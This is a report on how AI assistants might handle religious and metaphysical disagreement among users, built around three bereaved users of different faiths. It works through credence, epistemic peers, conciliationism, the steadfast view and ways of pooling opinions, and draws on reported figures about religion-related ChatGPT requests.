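# How AI Advisors Should Handle Religious and Metaphysical Disagreement Among Their Users

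## The question and the ideas it needs

General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about religion for people of every faith and of none. In this report, an assistant is a conversational AI system that many people consult for information and advice. Some religious questions have answers that anyone can look up, such as when Ramadan begins. Others are about what exists, such as whether there is a God, whether people have souls, and what follows death. Users disagree about these questions, and so do the scholars and traditions they trust. Developers therefore have to decide how confident an assistant should be in any answer and what it should say to the person asking.

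Take three people whose mothers have recently died: a Catholic, a Buddhist and an atheist. Each puts the same question to the same assistant. Does anything of my mother still exist? Catholic teaching is that her soul survives, awaits the resurrection of the body, and may benefit from prayer in the meantime. Most Buddhist schools deny that she ever had a permanent self, but teach that the stream of causes running through her life continues in another one. The atheist thinks her mind ended when her brain stopped. (Atheism as such is a view about gods and does not require this, but the two often go together, and this atheist holds both.)

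An assistant could tell all three that she lives on in their memories. That would offend nobody, but it would not answer the question, which the Catholic may be asking in order to decide whether to have a Mass said for her.

### Why a priest does not have this problem

A priest could easily answer the Catholic, who came to him partly because of his declared position. If the other two asked him, he would tell them the same thing, and they could discount it as what priests believe. A friend may have no settled view but knows the mourner, who can ask next week what the friend meant.

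An assistant talks to all three, and it has no declared creed that they can allow for when judging its answer. If it tells the Catholic that the soul survives, the Buddhist that something continues without a soul, and the atheist that nothing does, at most one of those answers is true. If it gives all three the same one of those answers, it contradicts what two grieving people believe about their mothers.

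Hospital chaplains and encyclopedias have long served people of all faiths. But patients can find out what a chaplain believes and ask for someone else, and readers can't ask an encyclopedia about their own case. An AI assistant answers follow-up questions in private and tailors its replies to the person asking.

A single model can also lean the same way in millions of conversations, whereas priests, imams, monks and sceptical relatives make different mistakes, so someone who listens to several of them is pulled in different directions. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* similarly argued that the values developers build in shape what chatbots tell people about grief and end-of-life care, and that there are few regulations and no agreed method for building those values in. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) urged religious leaders and spiritual practitioners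 to help shape how AI tools deal with faith.

ChatGPT receives about 70 million religion-related requests a week, according to OpenAI figures released in October 2026 and reported in The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). Between September 2025 and September 2026, about 45% of them concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. Some 22 million requests a week were about studying religious texts, and another 16 million were about practices and holidays. About 16 million more were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance, a category that includes the question about the dead mother. These requests are a small part of ChatGPT's use. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that it had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Still, if a hypothetical one in a thousand of those 16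 million requests about belief left the asker slightly more or less inclined to believe, that would be 16,000 shifts a week, and a bias in the model would push most of them in the same direction.

The percentages classify requests by subject, not by the asker's faith, so the 45% figure is not the share of askers who are Muslim. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* noted that some requests may come from people learning about another religion. The percentages for the five named religions add up to only 86%. OpenAI's report does not explain how the company recognises and counts requests about minority faiths such as modern Paganism, a question Tejeda y Moreno (2026) raised in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*.

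Alongside the figures, OpenAI wrote in a passage quoted by Christian Today that AI is not an "arbiter of religious truth" and should not become one, and that spiritual guidance is a job for believers, their leaders and their congregations. The Christian Post's *Sam Altman warns against AI gaining religious authority* (2026) reports that a few weeks earlier, a user of X asked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, to remove the false gods from a picture of Jesus among various deities and religious figures. Grok posted a picture of Jesus alone. In the exchange that followed, it cited the Bible and historical evidence for the empty tomb, and affirmed "that Jesus is the Son of God". Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was very uncomfortable with people ascribing "religious force or a surrender of human judgment to AI models". He did not say what had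 prompted the post, and some readers connected it instead to a story about meetings between Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and religious leaders.

### Credence

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), an introduction to the philosophical debate, describes putting a number on confidence as somewhat artificial, but uses numbers because they make cases easier to discuss precisely. Credences also widen the notion of disagreement to include people who share a belief but differ in how confident they are. If a Catholic has a credence of 0.95 that her mother's soul survives and her cousin has a credence of 0.6, both believe it, but they disagree in this wider sense.

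Ascribing a credence to an AI system means saying which number best fits the probabilities and advice it gives when asked in many different ways, regardless of what happens inside it.

Even on this thin notion, coherent credences in the three mourners' views must add up to 1, because exactly one of the views is true: her soul survives, something of her continues without a soul, or nothing of her does. An assistant that assured each mourner with 0.9 confidence that his or her own view was right would be giving credences that add up to 2.7, so the three replies cannot all express what it takes to be likely. Someone might still defend the replies on the ground that a bereaved person needs comfort more than accuracy. That would be a defence of the assistant's conduct, meaning what it says, withholds, recommends or declines, and conduct needs a separate argument from credence.

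Who disagrees with whom also depends on the exact claim. The Catholic and the Buddhist both accept that "something of her continues", while the atheist denies it. But only the Catholic accepts that "her soul continues". Anyone who wants an assistant to adjust its confidence to the balance of opinion has to specify the claim, because the choice can reverse the majority.

An assistant's starting credence also matters. Suppose one tradition supplied most of the training text on some doctrine, and this alone gave an assistant a credence of 0.9 in it. If the assistant then learns that many thoughtful people disagree and adjusts exactly as it should, the credence it ends with may still be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man whose prejudice has convinced him that Japan is a totalitarian state. He sees film of Japanese police beating protesters and keeps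 his opinion. He is right not to lose confidence because of the film, since it is not evidence against his opinion, but the opinion is still unreasonable because it came from prejudice.

### Epistemic peers

How much a disagreement should trouble you depends on who is disagreeing. An epistemic peer is someone about as likely as you to judge a given question correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the factors that affect this likelihood: cognitive ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions, biases, attentiveness and intellectual virtues. Peers need not match on every factor. A monk who has thought about death for forty years and a neurologist who knows what happens to a dying brain could be peers on a question about death, though they might not regard each other as peers.

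A "likelihood peer" is someone you think is as likely as you to get a question right, while a "conditional peer" is someone you would give even odds against yourself if the two of you disagreed. Suppose you are very confident that the planet is warming, and you think Taylor, whose opinion you have not heard, is as likely as you to get the question right. You may still think that if Taylor turns out to deny it, there is a 95% chance that you are the one who is right. Taylor is then your likelihood peer but not your conditional peer. Two students, Janice and Danny, are conditional peers. They have often reached different answers to the same mathematics homework, and in those cases each was right 40% of the time and both were wrong in the remaining 20%. When they next differ, and neither has any special advantage, Danny has no good reason to favour his own answer.

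The Catholic and the Buddhist could regard each other as you regard Taylor. Each can grant that the other is intelligent, sincere and well read, and still expect to be right if they differ about the soul. But they have no record like the students' to consult, because nobody has marked anyone's past answers about the afterlife. Without such a record, it is also hard to tell how reliable the assistant is compared with them. It has more background knowledge than either of them, possibly some biases from its training, and no experience of prayer or bereavement. The mourners would disagree about whether that lack of experience is a handicap.

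### Unresolved questions

Here, a question is unresolved when informed people have long disagreed about it and no test they all accept can settle it. A mathematical conjecture doesn't qualify, even if mathematicians disagree about it for a century, because they agree that a proof would settle it. Whether purgatory exists is unresolved, but anyone can find out whether the Catholic Church teaches that it does by reading the Church's catechism. Many of the requests in OpenAI's figures, including much of the largest group, which concerns religious texts, are probably closer to the question about Church teaching, and an assistant can answer those as it would any other question of fact.

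An unresolved question can still have an answer. The mother's soul either survives or does not, and one of the mourners may well be right. The proper credence also need not be 0.5. People also dispute which questions are unresolved, since many believers and many atheists think the evidence is good enough to settle such questions.

### Why silence is also a choice

A person can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment, but can only perform an action or not perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a doctor, Laksha, who has to choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues agree that the case is a tie, so she should suspend judgment about which treatment is better. But as long as she deliberates, her patient goes without surgery.

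An assistant is in Laksha's position whenever a question arrives. It may have a middling credence that anything of the mother survives, or no credence that stays steady when the question is rephrased, but it must still produce something. If it declines, the Catholic gets no help about the Mass and may think her question was improper. Sending her to a priest amounts to a recommendation, and so does listing four traditions' answers, since someone or something selected the four. When a mourner has not mentioned religion, the assistant makes a choice whether or not it raises the subject. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) covers work by researchers who want assistants to recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. In the exchange on X, Grok took a side before it had argued for anything, because its first reply was an edited picture.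 Refusing to edit the picture would also have been an act, though a much less conspicuous one.

We can restate a dispute about action as a dispute about belief by asking whether the claim "the assistant should tell her what it thinks" is true. That makes the dispute easier to argue about, but the assistant still has to either tell her or not.

So people can agree about the right credence but disagree about what the assistant should say, and they can agree about what it should say despite having different credences. Two designers could both think 0.2 is the right credence for survival after death but disagree about whether the assistant should tell the Catholic. A believer with a credence of 0.95 and an atheist with a credence of 0.05 could agree that the assistant should keep its verdict to itself. The assistant's credence does limit what it can honestly say, since an assistant with a credence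 of 0.2 cannot sincerely assert that the soul survives, but many replies remain open.

### Three views of religious diversity

Philosophers of religion have their own classification of views about religious diversity. Exclusivism is the view that one religious position is true, or closest to the truth, and that those which contradict it are mistaken. Inclusivism is the view that one religion has the truth most fully, but that others have part of it and their followers can also reach salvation or liberation. The British philosopher John Hick's pluralism is the view that the great religions are different human responses to one ultimate reality, which he called the Real and believed to be beyond human concepts.

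The atheist mourner fits awkwardly into this scheme. She agrees with the exclusivist that contradictory doctrines cannot all be true, and she thinks the religious ones are false. An assistant built on any of the three views would have to account for her. Hick's pluralism has the least obvious place for her, because she denies that there is a transcendent reality for religions to respond to.

### Five positions and where they part

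Five positions on what an assistant should do have serious defenders or clear models in existing thought.

1. Conciliationism holds that disagreement with a peer requires you to lower your confidence; on its strong form, the equal weight view, the peer's opinion counts as much as your own. An assistant on this model would hold no confident view about the mother.
2. The steadfast view holds that you may sometimes keep your confidence although a peer disagrees. An assistant that had weighed the arguments and found one side better could go on thinking so.
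3. Hick's pluralism would have the assistant treat the Catholic's and the Buddhist's answers as two human responses to the same reality.
4. A multi-view answer sets out the main positions on the question and endorses none of them, so that all three mourners could receive much the same reply.
5. An assistant could answer from within the user's own tradition, telling the Catholic what Catholics hold and the Buddhist what Buddhists hold, and saying that this is what it is doing.

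Conciliationism and the steadfast view concern how confident to be in a belief. Multi-view answers and answers from within a tradition are ways of responding to users, so a designer could combine either view with either kind of answer. Hick's pluralism is a claim about religion itself, with implications for both confidence and responses.

The five positions differ on three points. The first is whose disagreement should count, and on which questions, since a rule about peers can't be applied until someone says who the peers are. The second is what it would take to treat the religions and non-belief even-handedly. How assistants behave now bears on whether any of the five could achieve this. The third is whether an AI that has reached a view about God or the soul should say what it thinks is true.

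## Lowering confidence when informed people disagree

The best-known example in favour of conciliationism is the restaurant bill in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007). Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. You work out the shares in your head and get $43, but your friend does the same and gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when your answers differed, she was right as often as you. Neither of you is tired, has drunk more wine, or feels more or less sure than usual.

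Christensen thinks you should now lower your confidence in $43 until you give $43 and $45 roughly equal credence. Even opponents of conciliationism mostly accept this verdict about the bill, but they dispute how far it extends to other subjects.

Getting $43 when you did the sum isn't enough to show that your friend slipped, because she did it too and got $45. Christensen compares two watches of the same make, both reliable so far, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. Wearing one of them gives you no reason to trust it more. Unlike a watch's workings, your own reasoning is something you can follow from the inside, so Christensen also considers two equally good weather forecasters who have not yet studied the day's data. Each has to say that if their forecasts differ, they are equally likely to be wrong. Both already know that they will have reasoning that looks convincing, so having it later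 doesn't change those odds. The same applies to you and your friend at dinner.

Religious questions call for judgement rather than calculation, and Christensen also discusses cases of that kind. Two doctors study the same patient. One gives 65% to the first of two possible diagnoses and 35% to the second, and the other has the figures reversed. If the first doctor knows that her colleague is slightly more reliable, she should treat for the second disease, as you would want her to if you were the patient. That means moving more than halfway towards her colleague's view. If a slight difference in reliability requires that much, two equally reliable doctors should both settle on 50% for each diagnosis.

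Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, named the equal weight view and argued for it by showing that denying it leads to an absurd result. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If you were entitled to be 70% confident that you are right each time you disagree, then after a hundred disagreements you would expect to have been right in about 70 and your friend in about 30. You would then have strong evidence that you are the better judge, even though you have only compared your opinions with hers. Elga concludes that you were not entitled to be 70% confident.

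His exact rule is that you should give yourself the same probability of being right as you would have before thinking the question through, if you had known then what you have since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. For example, if you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day turns out hot, you may favour your own answer.

### The independence principle

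Both arguments depend on a requirement that Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls Independence. When you judge how much weight to give someone's opinion in deciding whether to change your own, you may not rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion. Otherwise anyone could argue, "She denies it, but it's true, so she's wrong and I can ignore her." A layperson could dismiss a whole field of experts this way.

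The principle still lets you dismiss some people's answers. If your friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can stay with $43. Christensen justifies this by the kind of reasoning each of you used, since checking an answer against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and your friend has evidently not done it.

Christensen imagines two people who can tell at a glance whether an eight-digit number is prime, with equally good but imperfect records. One "sees" that a number is prime, and the other "sees" that it isn't. Each should become less confident, even though the answer still looks obvious. This case resembles some religious disagreements more closely than the bill example does, since God's presence can seem as evident to one person as his absence seems to another.

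So the Catholic mourner can't dismiss the Buddhist's opinion by assuming that souls exist and he is therefore wrong. She could discount it if she learned that he had never heard the arguments for the soul, or had made up his mind during a fever. He may examine how she came to her belief in the same way.

Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, argues for a narrower principle that sets aside only the reasoning the disagreement puts in doubt. His example is Rory, an editor, whose colleague Max tells her that the Black Death never happened. The two are peers on common historical knowledge, so she may not use it to answer Max. But she may rely on a detailed article about the plague that she recently read, because it goes beyond what they share. Justin admits that the difficulty returns if Max has read the article too. A believer might want to treat her experience in prayer as Rory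 treats the article. A Buddhist could cite decades of meditation in reply, and they would then need some way to compare the two kinds of experience.

### Evidence about your own reasoning

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable your reasoning is, rather than about the question itself. In an interview with 3:16, Christensen called it "a weird, indirect sort of evidence". His clearest example is a doctor who works out a dose of medicine and then learns that someone earlier gave her a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such tasks. She has learned nothing new about the patient or the medicine, and her figure may well be correct, but she can no longer be confident in it and has to get someone to check it.

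Conciliationists say that a peer's disagreement works the same way. You know that you sometimes misjudge evidence. When someone equally reliable looks at the same evidence and reaches a different answer, at least one of you has probably misjudged it. Setting aside the disputed reasoning, you have no more reason to think the mistake is hers than yours. So you should be less confident in your reasoning, and therefore in its conclusion.

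Justin adapts an example in which two copy-editors count the mistakes in many texts. In 80% of cases they agree and are right, in 10% they agree and are wrong, and in 10% they disagree, with each of them right half the time. Before they compare notes, each editor has an 85% chance of being right. Once they find that they disagree, the chance falls to 50%. The mere possibility of disagreement doesn't lower the chance, because the 85% figure already accounts for it.

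On this explanation, the other person's opinion is evidence, not a demand. In *Conciliation without Command*, Chaturvedi and Kashyap defend this reading against Fabienne Peter's proposal that peers owe it to each other to adjust their beliefs. They point out that disagreement with someone absent can also call for a change of mind, even though nobody is there to demand it. An assistant learns most of what it knows about religious disagreement from absent people, many of them dead.

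The main objection to conciliationism is that the original evidence seems to stop mattering once peers compromise. Thomas Kelly, whose total evidence view says to weigh the arguments alongside the opinions, imagines two peers with credences of 0.7 and 0.9 in a claim that their evidence supports only to 0.2. They compromise on 0.8, which is surely not rational. Christensen agrees, but replies that conciliationism describes the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and can't undo every earlier mistake. This reply is convincing, but it limits what conciliationism can achieve. If several traditions have all misjudged the evidence about death, a perfect compromise between them will be wrong too.

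### Applying the argument to religion

Feldman begins *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* with a class he taught to philosophy and religion students. They held many religious views, respected one another, and "agreed to disagree", accepting that reasonable people can differ. Feldman asks what that attitude can mean once everyone has heard the others' reasons.

According to Zargar's *The Philosopher Disagreeing with Oneself*, Feldman rejects each way that two disagreeing peers might both be reasonable. He argues that they can't reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence, because a body of evidence supports only one attitude to a claim. Different starting points don't justify the disagreement, since people can ask what supports those too. Private evidence doesn't justify it either, nor does the belief that one is the better judge. Feldman concludes that the reasonable response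 is to suspend judgement. In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, he adds that a dispute over fundamental principles can be resolved rationally even if nobody wins, because both sides can suspend judgement.

Christensen thinks that if a religious disagreement is like one between two equally good weather forecasters, a believer who ignores it is irrational. But if it is more like a disagreement with a mother who thinks her child is the best violinist in the school, one side has an independent reason to discount the other. He also rejects the students' tolerance as unstable. A doctor could hardly tell a colleague that their diagnoses are equally well supported, then prescribe an excruciating treatment based on her own because she reached it herself. Christensen no longer thinks conciliationism is closely tied to the claim that evidence permits only one rational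 response.

Holley (2013), in *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality*, objects that Feldman treats religious disputes like ordinary ones, in which people share most of their background assumptions. The two diners agree about what is on the bill and how to add, whereas the Catholic and the atheist disagree about whether scripture is evidence at all. This is a serious difficulty for Feldman's argument, which needs some neutral way to assess starting points. It is less of a problem for the weaker claim that disagreement is some evidence of error, because the Catholic can still notice that thoughtful people start from different assumptions and wonder whether her own are right.

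### Two ways to average

Suppose the three mourners are peers and theirs are the only opinions that count. The Catholic has a credence of 0.99 that something of a person survives death, the Buddhist 0.9, and the atheist 0.05. Croce's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* gives the textbook case of "splitting the difference", in which two people with credences of 0.8 and 0.4 both move to 0.6. Averaging the mourners' credences in the same way gives (0.99 + 0.9 + 0.05) ÷ 3, so all three would move to about 0.65.

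Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so credences of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.05 become odds of 99, 9 and about 0.053. The product of these odds is about 46.9, and their geometric mean is the cube root of that, about 3.6. Odds of 3.6 correspond to a credence of 3.6 ÷ 4.6, or about 0.78.

The rules give different results because one averages probabilities and the other averages odds. Credences of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost the same as probabilities, but as odds they are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. If the Catholic moved from 0.99 to 0.999, the plain average would stay at about 0.65, but the geometric mean would rise to 0.89. If instead the atheist moved from 0.05 to 0.001, the plain average would fall to 0.63 and the geometric mean to 0.49. Averaging odds therefore gives more influence to people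 who are nearly certain. A single credence of exactly 0 would make the result 0 whatever the others thought, unless someone else's credence was exactly 1, in which case the result would be undefined.

That seems like a good reason to prefer the plain average, but its result depends on whether people average before or after taking in new evidence. Suppose all three mourners accept evidence that triples the odds of survival. They reach 0.85 if they average first and then take in the evidence, but 0.70 if each takes it in before they average. The geometric mean gives 0.92 in either order.

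Dividing the claim into its parts brings out a different problem. Suppose the mourners' credences are as follows.

| Claim | Catholic | Buddhist | Atheist | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soul survives | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Something continues without a soul | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Nothing survives | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
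| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Coherent credences in the three claims add up to 1, but averaging the odds separately for each row produces credences that add up to 0.61. A standard repair is to take the geometric mean of the credences in each row and then scale the results so that they add up to 1. But that gives survival in some form a credence of 0.65 instead of 0.78, merely because the table splits survival into two claims.

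Plain averaging can also go wrong if people apply it to only some claims. Justin discusses a problem raised by Jehle and Fitelson, in which two people are peers about only some of a set of alternatives. If they average only where they are peers, their credences may no longer add up to 1, so they have to adjust their other credences too.

The equal weight view doesn't require a person's revised credence to fall between the two original opinions. Christensen imagines that he has a credence of 0.92, which he has kept slightly low because he knows he makes mistakes, and then learns that a peer has independently reached 0.91. Her opinion is a sign that he has not made a mistake, so he should raise his credence above 0.92. Elga also says that his own view is not a rule of averaging. Feldman (2009) goes further and denies that any general principle about disagreement is true, other than that people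 should follow their evidence.

An assistant's designers would therefore have to choose a rule themselves, since conciliationism doesn't specify one. They could also use a range instead of a single number. Christensen notes that many philosophers represent the rational attitude this way when evidence is thin, and "somewhere between 0.65 and 0.78" may be as precise an answer as this method can support.

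### Why the view looks apt for an assistant

A Catholic who lowered her credence to 0.65 might find it harder to pray, or to keep promises she made because of her faith. Holley argues that even if Feldman is right about the norms of evidence, it doesn't follow that people should suspend judgement about religion. Christensen concedes that inquiry may sometimes go better when researchers are irrationally confident in their pet theories.

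An assistant has no parents who raised it in a faith, has made no vows, and has no congregation that would feel betrayed if it changed its mind. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen keeps his beliefs despite disagreement, and suspects that he has some insight he can't communicate to his opponents. It is hard to see what would entitle an assistant to say the same about its views on the soul. It is more like the doctor who may have been drugged, since training could have biased its judgement in ways that it can't detect by thinking harder.

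Having no loyalties makes it easier for an assistant to lower its confidence when informed people disagree, but it doesn't make the assistant's starting point neutral. Lopsided training text can bias an assistant somewhat as an upbringing biases a person, and if the assistant estimates informed opinion by how often a view appears in that text, it will count the bias as evidence.

A further question is whether the assistant should count its own judgement. Christensen considers a third party who looks at the evidence and then learns that two peers disagree about it. This person should weigh the evidence as well as the two opinions. If an assistant read the arguments and reached a credence of 0.3 in survival, and it counted itself as a fourth peer, the plain average would fall from 0.65 to 0.56.

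Conciliation also differs from deferring to whoever is in the conversation. An assistant that has already taken account of what Catholics believe learns very little when one more Catholic tells it that the soul survives death. If it raised its credence in survival when talking to her and lowered it when talking to an atheist, it would be counting the same evidence more than once. But a new argument from a user may give the assistant reason to change its credence.

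A credence of 0.65 also doesn't mean that all views are equally good. At most one of the three views in the table is true, and the assistant can think some arguments for each of them are poor. Pooling doesn't always produce a middling credence either, since a claim that almost every informed person rejects will get a low one. And the figure doesn't determine what the assistant should do. It could report the figure, describe the disagreement without giving it, or help the Catholic arrange a Mass without discussing probabilities.

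### Whether the view undermines itself

Philosophers disagree about conciliationism, so a conciliationist who regards some of the critics as peers should become less confident in it. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who defends keeping religious beliefs despite disagreement, said that the proponent of equal weight "shoots himself in the foot". This is a practical problem for an assistant's designers, because applying the rule to itself would seem to give the assistant a reason not to use it.

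*How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), a later chapter by Elga, accepts that a rule of always conciliating is incoherent when applied to itself, and recommends conciliating about everything except disagreement itself. Elga defends the exception by comparing the rule to a consumer magazine that rates toasters, cars and consumer magazines. The magazine has to rank itself first, because if it recommended a rival that gave different advice about toasters, nobody could follow all its recommendations.

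Weintraub, in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, answers that a ratings magazine can't simply declare itself the best. It has to come out first by the tests it applies to everything else, and the equal weight view seems to fail its own test. Christensen had similarly argued that people are as likely to make mistakes about disagreement as about anything else, so the reason for conciliating also applies to disagreements about how to handle disagreement.

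John Pittard tried to give the exception a better basis. If your opponent thinks that nobody should ever change their mind because of disagreement, you can defer to his opinion by lowering your confidence in conciliationism, but you would then be rejecting his way of reasoning, which recommends keeping it. Pittard concludes that standing firm is just as deferential, and so permissible. Weintraub replies that this is hardly a compromise, because you would follow your opponent's method once and then your own in every later dispute.

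Her own solution is to apply the rule to itself first. This settles how far to trust it before using it on other questions, just as a driver who suspects that her brakes are faulty checks them before setting out. She takes the calculation from Matt Weiner. Suppose you start out certain of the equal weight view, and your opponent is certain that one should never budge. Let *c* be the credence you end up with in the equal weight view. If that view is right, you should move to ½, and if your opponent is right, you should stay at 1. Weighting these two values by *c* and 1 − *c* gives *c* = ½*c* + (1 − *c*), so *c* = 2/3, at which point you no longer need to move under the rule.

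Dividing credence between splitting the difference and staying put also reduces the effect of other disagreements. If the Catholic (0.99) met only the atheist (0.05), splitting the difference would take her to 0.52. With a credence of 2/3 in that rule and 1/3 in staying put, she ends at about 0.68. Christensen finds something incoherent in this kind of reasoning, because the more you trust the rule, the more it requires you to distrust it. Weintraub calls this odd but harmless. The drawback for an assistant is that the one-third weight on staying put goes to its starting credence, which came from training.

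Justin defends conciliationism against Dixon's 2024 paper *No Hope for Conciliationism*. Dixon argues that if peers who disagree must suspend belief, they must suspend belief in conciliationism, because peers disagree about that too. Dixon adds that any defence fails in the same way, because it will rest on premises that other peers reject. Justin replies that this argument depends on treating belief as all or nothing. If conciliation means averaging credences, the outcome depends on how confident the peers are. Suppose seven philosophers have a credence of 0.8 in conciliationism and two have 0.1. The average is 0.64, so the seven lose some confidence but still think conciliationism is more likely true than false.

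That shows that conciliationism need not defeat itself. It doesn't show that opinion among philosophers is in fact so favourable, and Justin doesn't claim that it is. He divides the view into four parts: an account of what makes people peers, the independence principle, equal weight, and the claim that evidence about your reliability should change your belief about the question itself. He says the fourth remains open and concerns much more than disagreement, but he expects conciliationism to follow if it is true. Designers can accept this uncertainty, since they have to adopt some policy and every alternative is disputed too.

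### Scepticism about everything contested

Critics also complain that conciliationism leaves people with hardly any convictions. Informed people disagree about ethics and politics as well as God, so a consistent conciliationist would seem to have no firm view on any of them. Elga calls this the problem of "spinelessness".

His answer is that we have fewer peers than we think. Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed related questions, such as whether human beings have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of them. So even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. Beth is therefore not her peer on that question, and the equal weight view lets Ann keep her opinion.

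This lets people keep many of their convictions, but it also lets them discount almost anyone who disagrees with them about enough related things. The Catholic and the atheist could each dismiss the other for being wrong about God, miracles and scripture. The reasoning is especially doubtful for an assistant, because its opinions on the related questions come from the same training as its opinion on the disputed one.

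Christensen is more willing to accept the sceptical result. He points out that peers hardly disagree about large parts of mathematics, science and everyday knowledge. Disagreement is common where evidence is scarce or people are bad at assessing it. Confidence is least justified on those subjects, so he thinks less confidence there would be an improvement. This is plausible for life after death, but harder to accept for moral questions on which a user may need the assistant to be firm, such as whether parents may beat a child for leaving their religion. If some informed people defend the practice, a conciliationist assistant must either find independent grounds for discounting their view or become a little less sure that the beating is wrong.

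### What the three mourners would hear

Each mourner asked whether anything of his or her mother still exists. If only these three opinions counted, a conciliationist assistant that chose to disclose its credence would give every mourner the same answer. It would say that it thinks survival in some form is somewhat more likely than not, that it isn't confident, and that another reasonable way of combining the opinions would give a different figure.

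The assistant would also tell the Catholic that, on the plain average, it gives the survival of the soul a probability of only about 0.35. It could add that this doesn't make a Mass pointless, since the Mass takes her little effort and would matter a great deal if the Church is right. It would tell the Buddhist that it finds some form of continuation more likely than not but gives his own account of it only about 0.30. It would tell the atheist that it considers the end of her mother's existence a serious possibility, at about 0.35, but doesn't share her near certainty.

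## Holding to a conclusion despite disagreement

A conciliationist assistant could tell the three mourners that survival in some form has a probability of about 0.65 based only on their credences, without examining any arguments about the soul. Defenders of the steadfast view object that the mourners' opinions have value only as responses to evidence, which the assistant can also examine.

### Why the original evidence still counts

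In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly asks how two peers should respond to their disagreement when one has reasoned well and the other badly. In a jury version of his case, you and another juror have heard the same testimony and have equally good records of judging such evidence. The testimony makes guilt unlikely. You see this and give guilt a credence of 0.2, while the other juror badly overrates the case against the defendant and gives it 0.8. The equal weight view requires both of you to move to 0.5, so you each move by the same amount even though only the other juror made a mistake.

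Kelly accepts that she should move a long way and that you should move a little, but he objects to you both moving the same distance. Once you have compared notes, you each have the testimony, your verdict and her verdict to go on, but under the equal weight view the testimony makes no difference to the result. Someone who had heard only the two verdicts would be right to settle on 0.5, but you heard the testimony as well.

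Kelly offers no formula, but a simple one shows how the two views differ. Let *p* be your confidence that you, rather than she, read the testimony correctly. If you did, the right credence in guilt is 0.2, and if she did, it is 0.8, so your revised credence should be 0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*). This gives 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.35 when *p* is 0.75. Under the independence principle, *p* stays at 0.5 because you can't use the disputed reasoning to decide who is right. Kelly would let *p* go higher, since people who follow evidence correctly usually have some awareness that they are doing so.

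He also considers the case of a single juror. If averaging opinions settles what four, three or two peers should believe, it is hard to see why it wouldn't do the same for one. But the average of one opinion is that opinion, so whatever you concluded from the testimony would become reasonable as soon as you concluded it. A conciliationist can answer that when you are alone, nothing has yet cast doubt on your reasoning. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain why the testimony should stop mattering altogether once a second juror speaks.

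On Kelly's view, you cannot set *p* to 1. Suppose you are a mathematician who has proved a famous conjecture, and you recognise that your proof is sound. You show it to a colleague, who studies it carefully and says it is unsound. A second colleague independently says the same, then a third, and eventually the whole profession. It would be unreasonable to remain practically certain. The first colleague should already have moved you a little, because if you could ignore her completely, you could ignore the second on the same grounds, and so on through all the others.

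How far someone should change their view in response to disagreement depends on how strong their evidence is. If two people with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race and see different winners, each has only how the finish looked as evidence, so they should suspend judgement. A sound proof is much stronger evidence, and one colleague's doubts shouldn't count for much against it.

The juror who reasoned badly will also think that she reasoned well. Kelly replies that feeling certain is not what makes a belief reasonable. He adds that two people who exchange reasons are better placed than two people comparing thermometers, because they can examine each other's reasoning and may find the mistake. In an argument about the soul, however, the Catholic and the atheist would each report finding the mistake in the other's reasoning. Kelly may be right about which credence is reasonable, but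 he gives designers no test an assistant could use to find out whether it is in the position of the juror who reasoned well or the one who reasoned badly.

He also warns against being impressed by how many people hold a view. The case for Islam would be no stronger today, he writes, if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. Additional opinions add evidence only if people reached them independently, so someone who simply adopts her teacher's belief adds nothing to the teacher's opinion. Judges who are bound to respond to the evidence in the same way aren't independent either, so a million copies of one assistant agreeing about God would amount to one opinion. The number of people who hold a religious view is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. The arguments on religious questions also fall short of proof, so neither the numbers nor the arguments can simply override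 the other.

### When the evidence permits more than one response

Kelly also believes that a single body of evidence can permit more than one reasonable credence, although his main argument doesn't depend on this. Suppose you have a credence of 0.7 in some claim and I have a slightly lower one, based on the same evidence. Each of us already thinks the other's credence would be reasonable. When we compare notes, it is hard to see why either of us should change.

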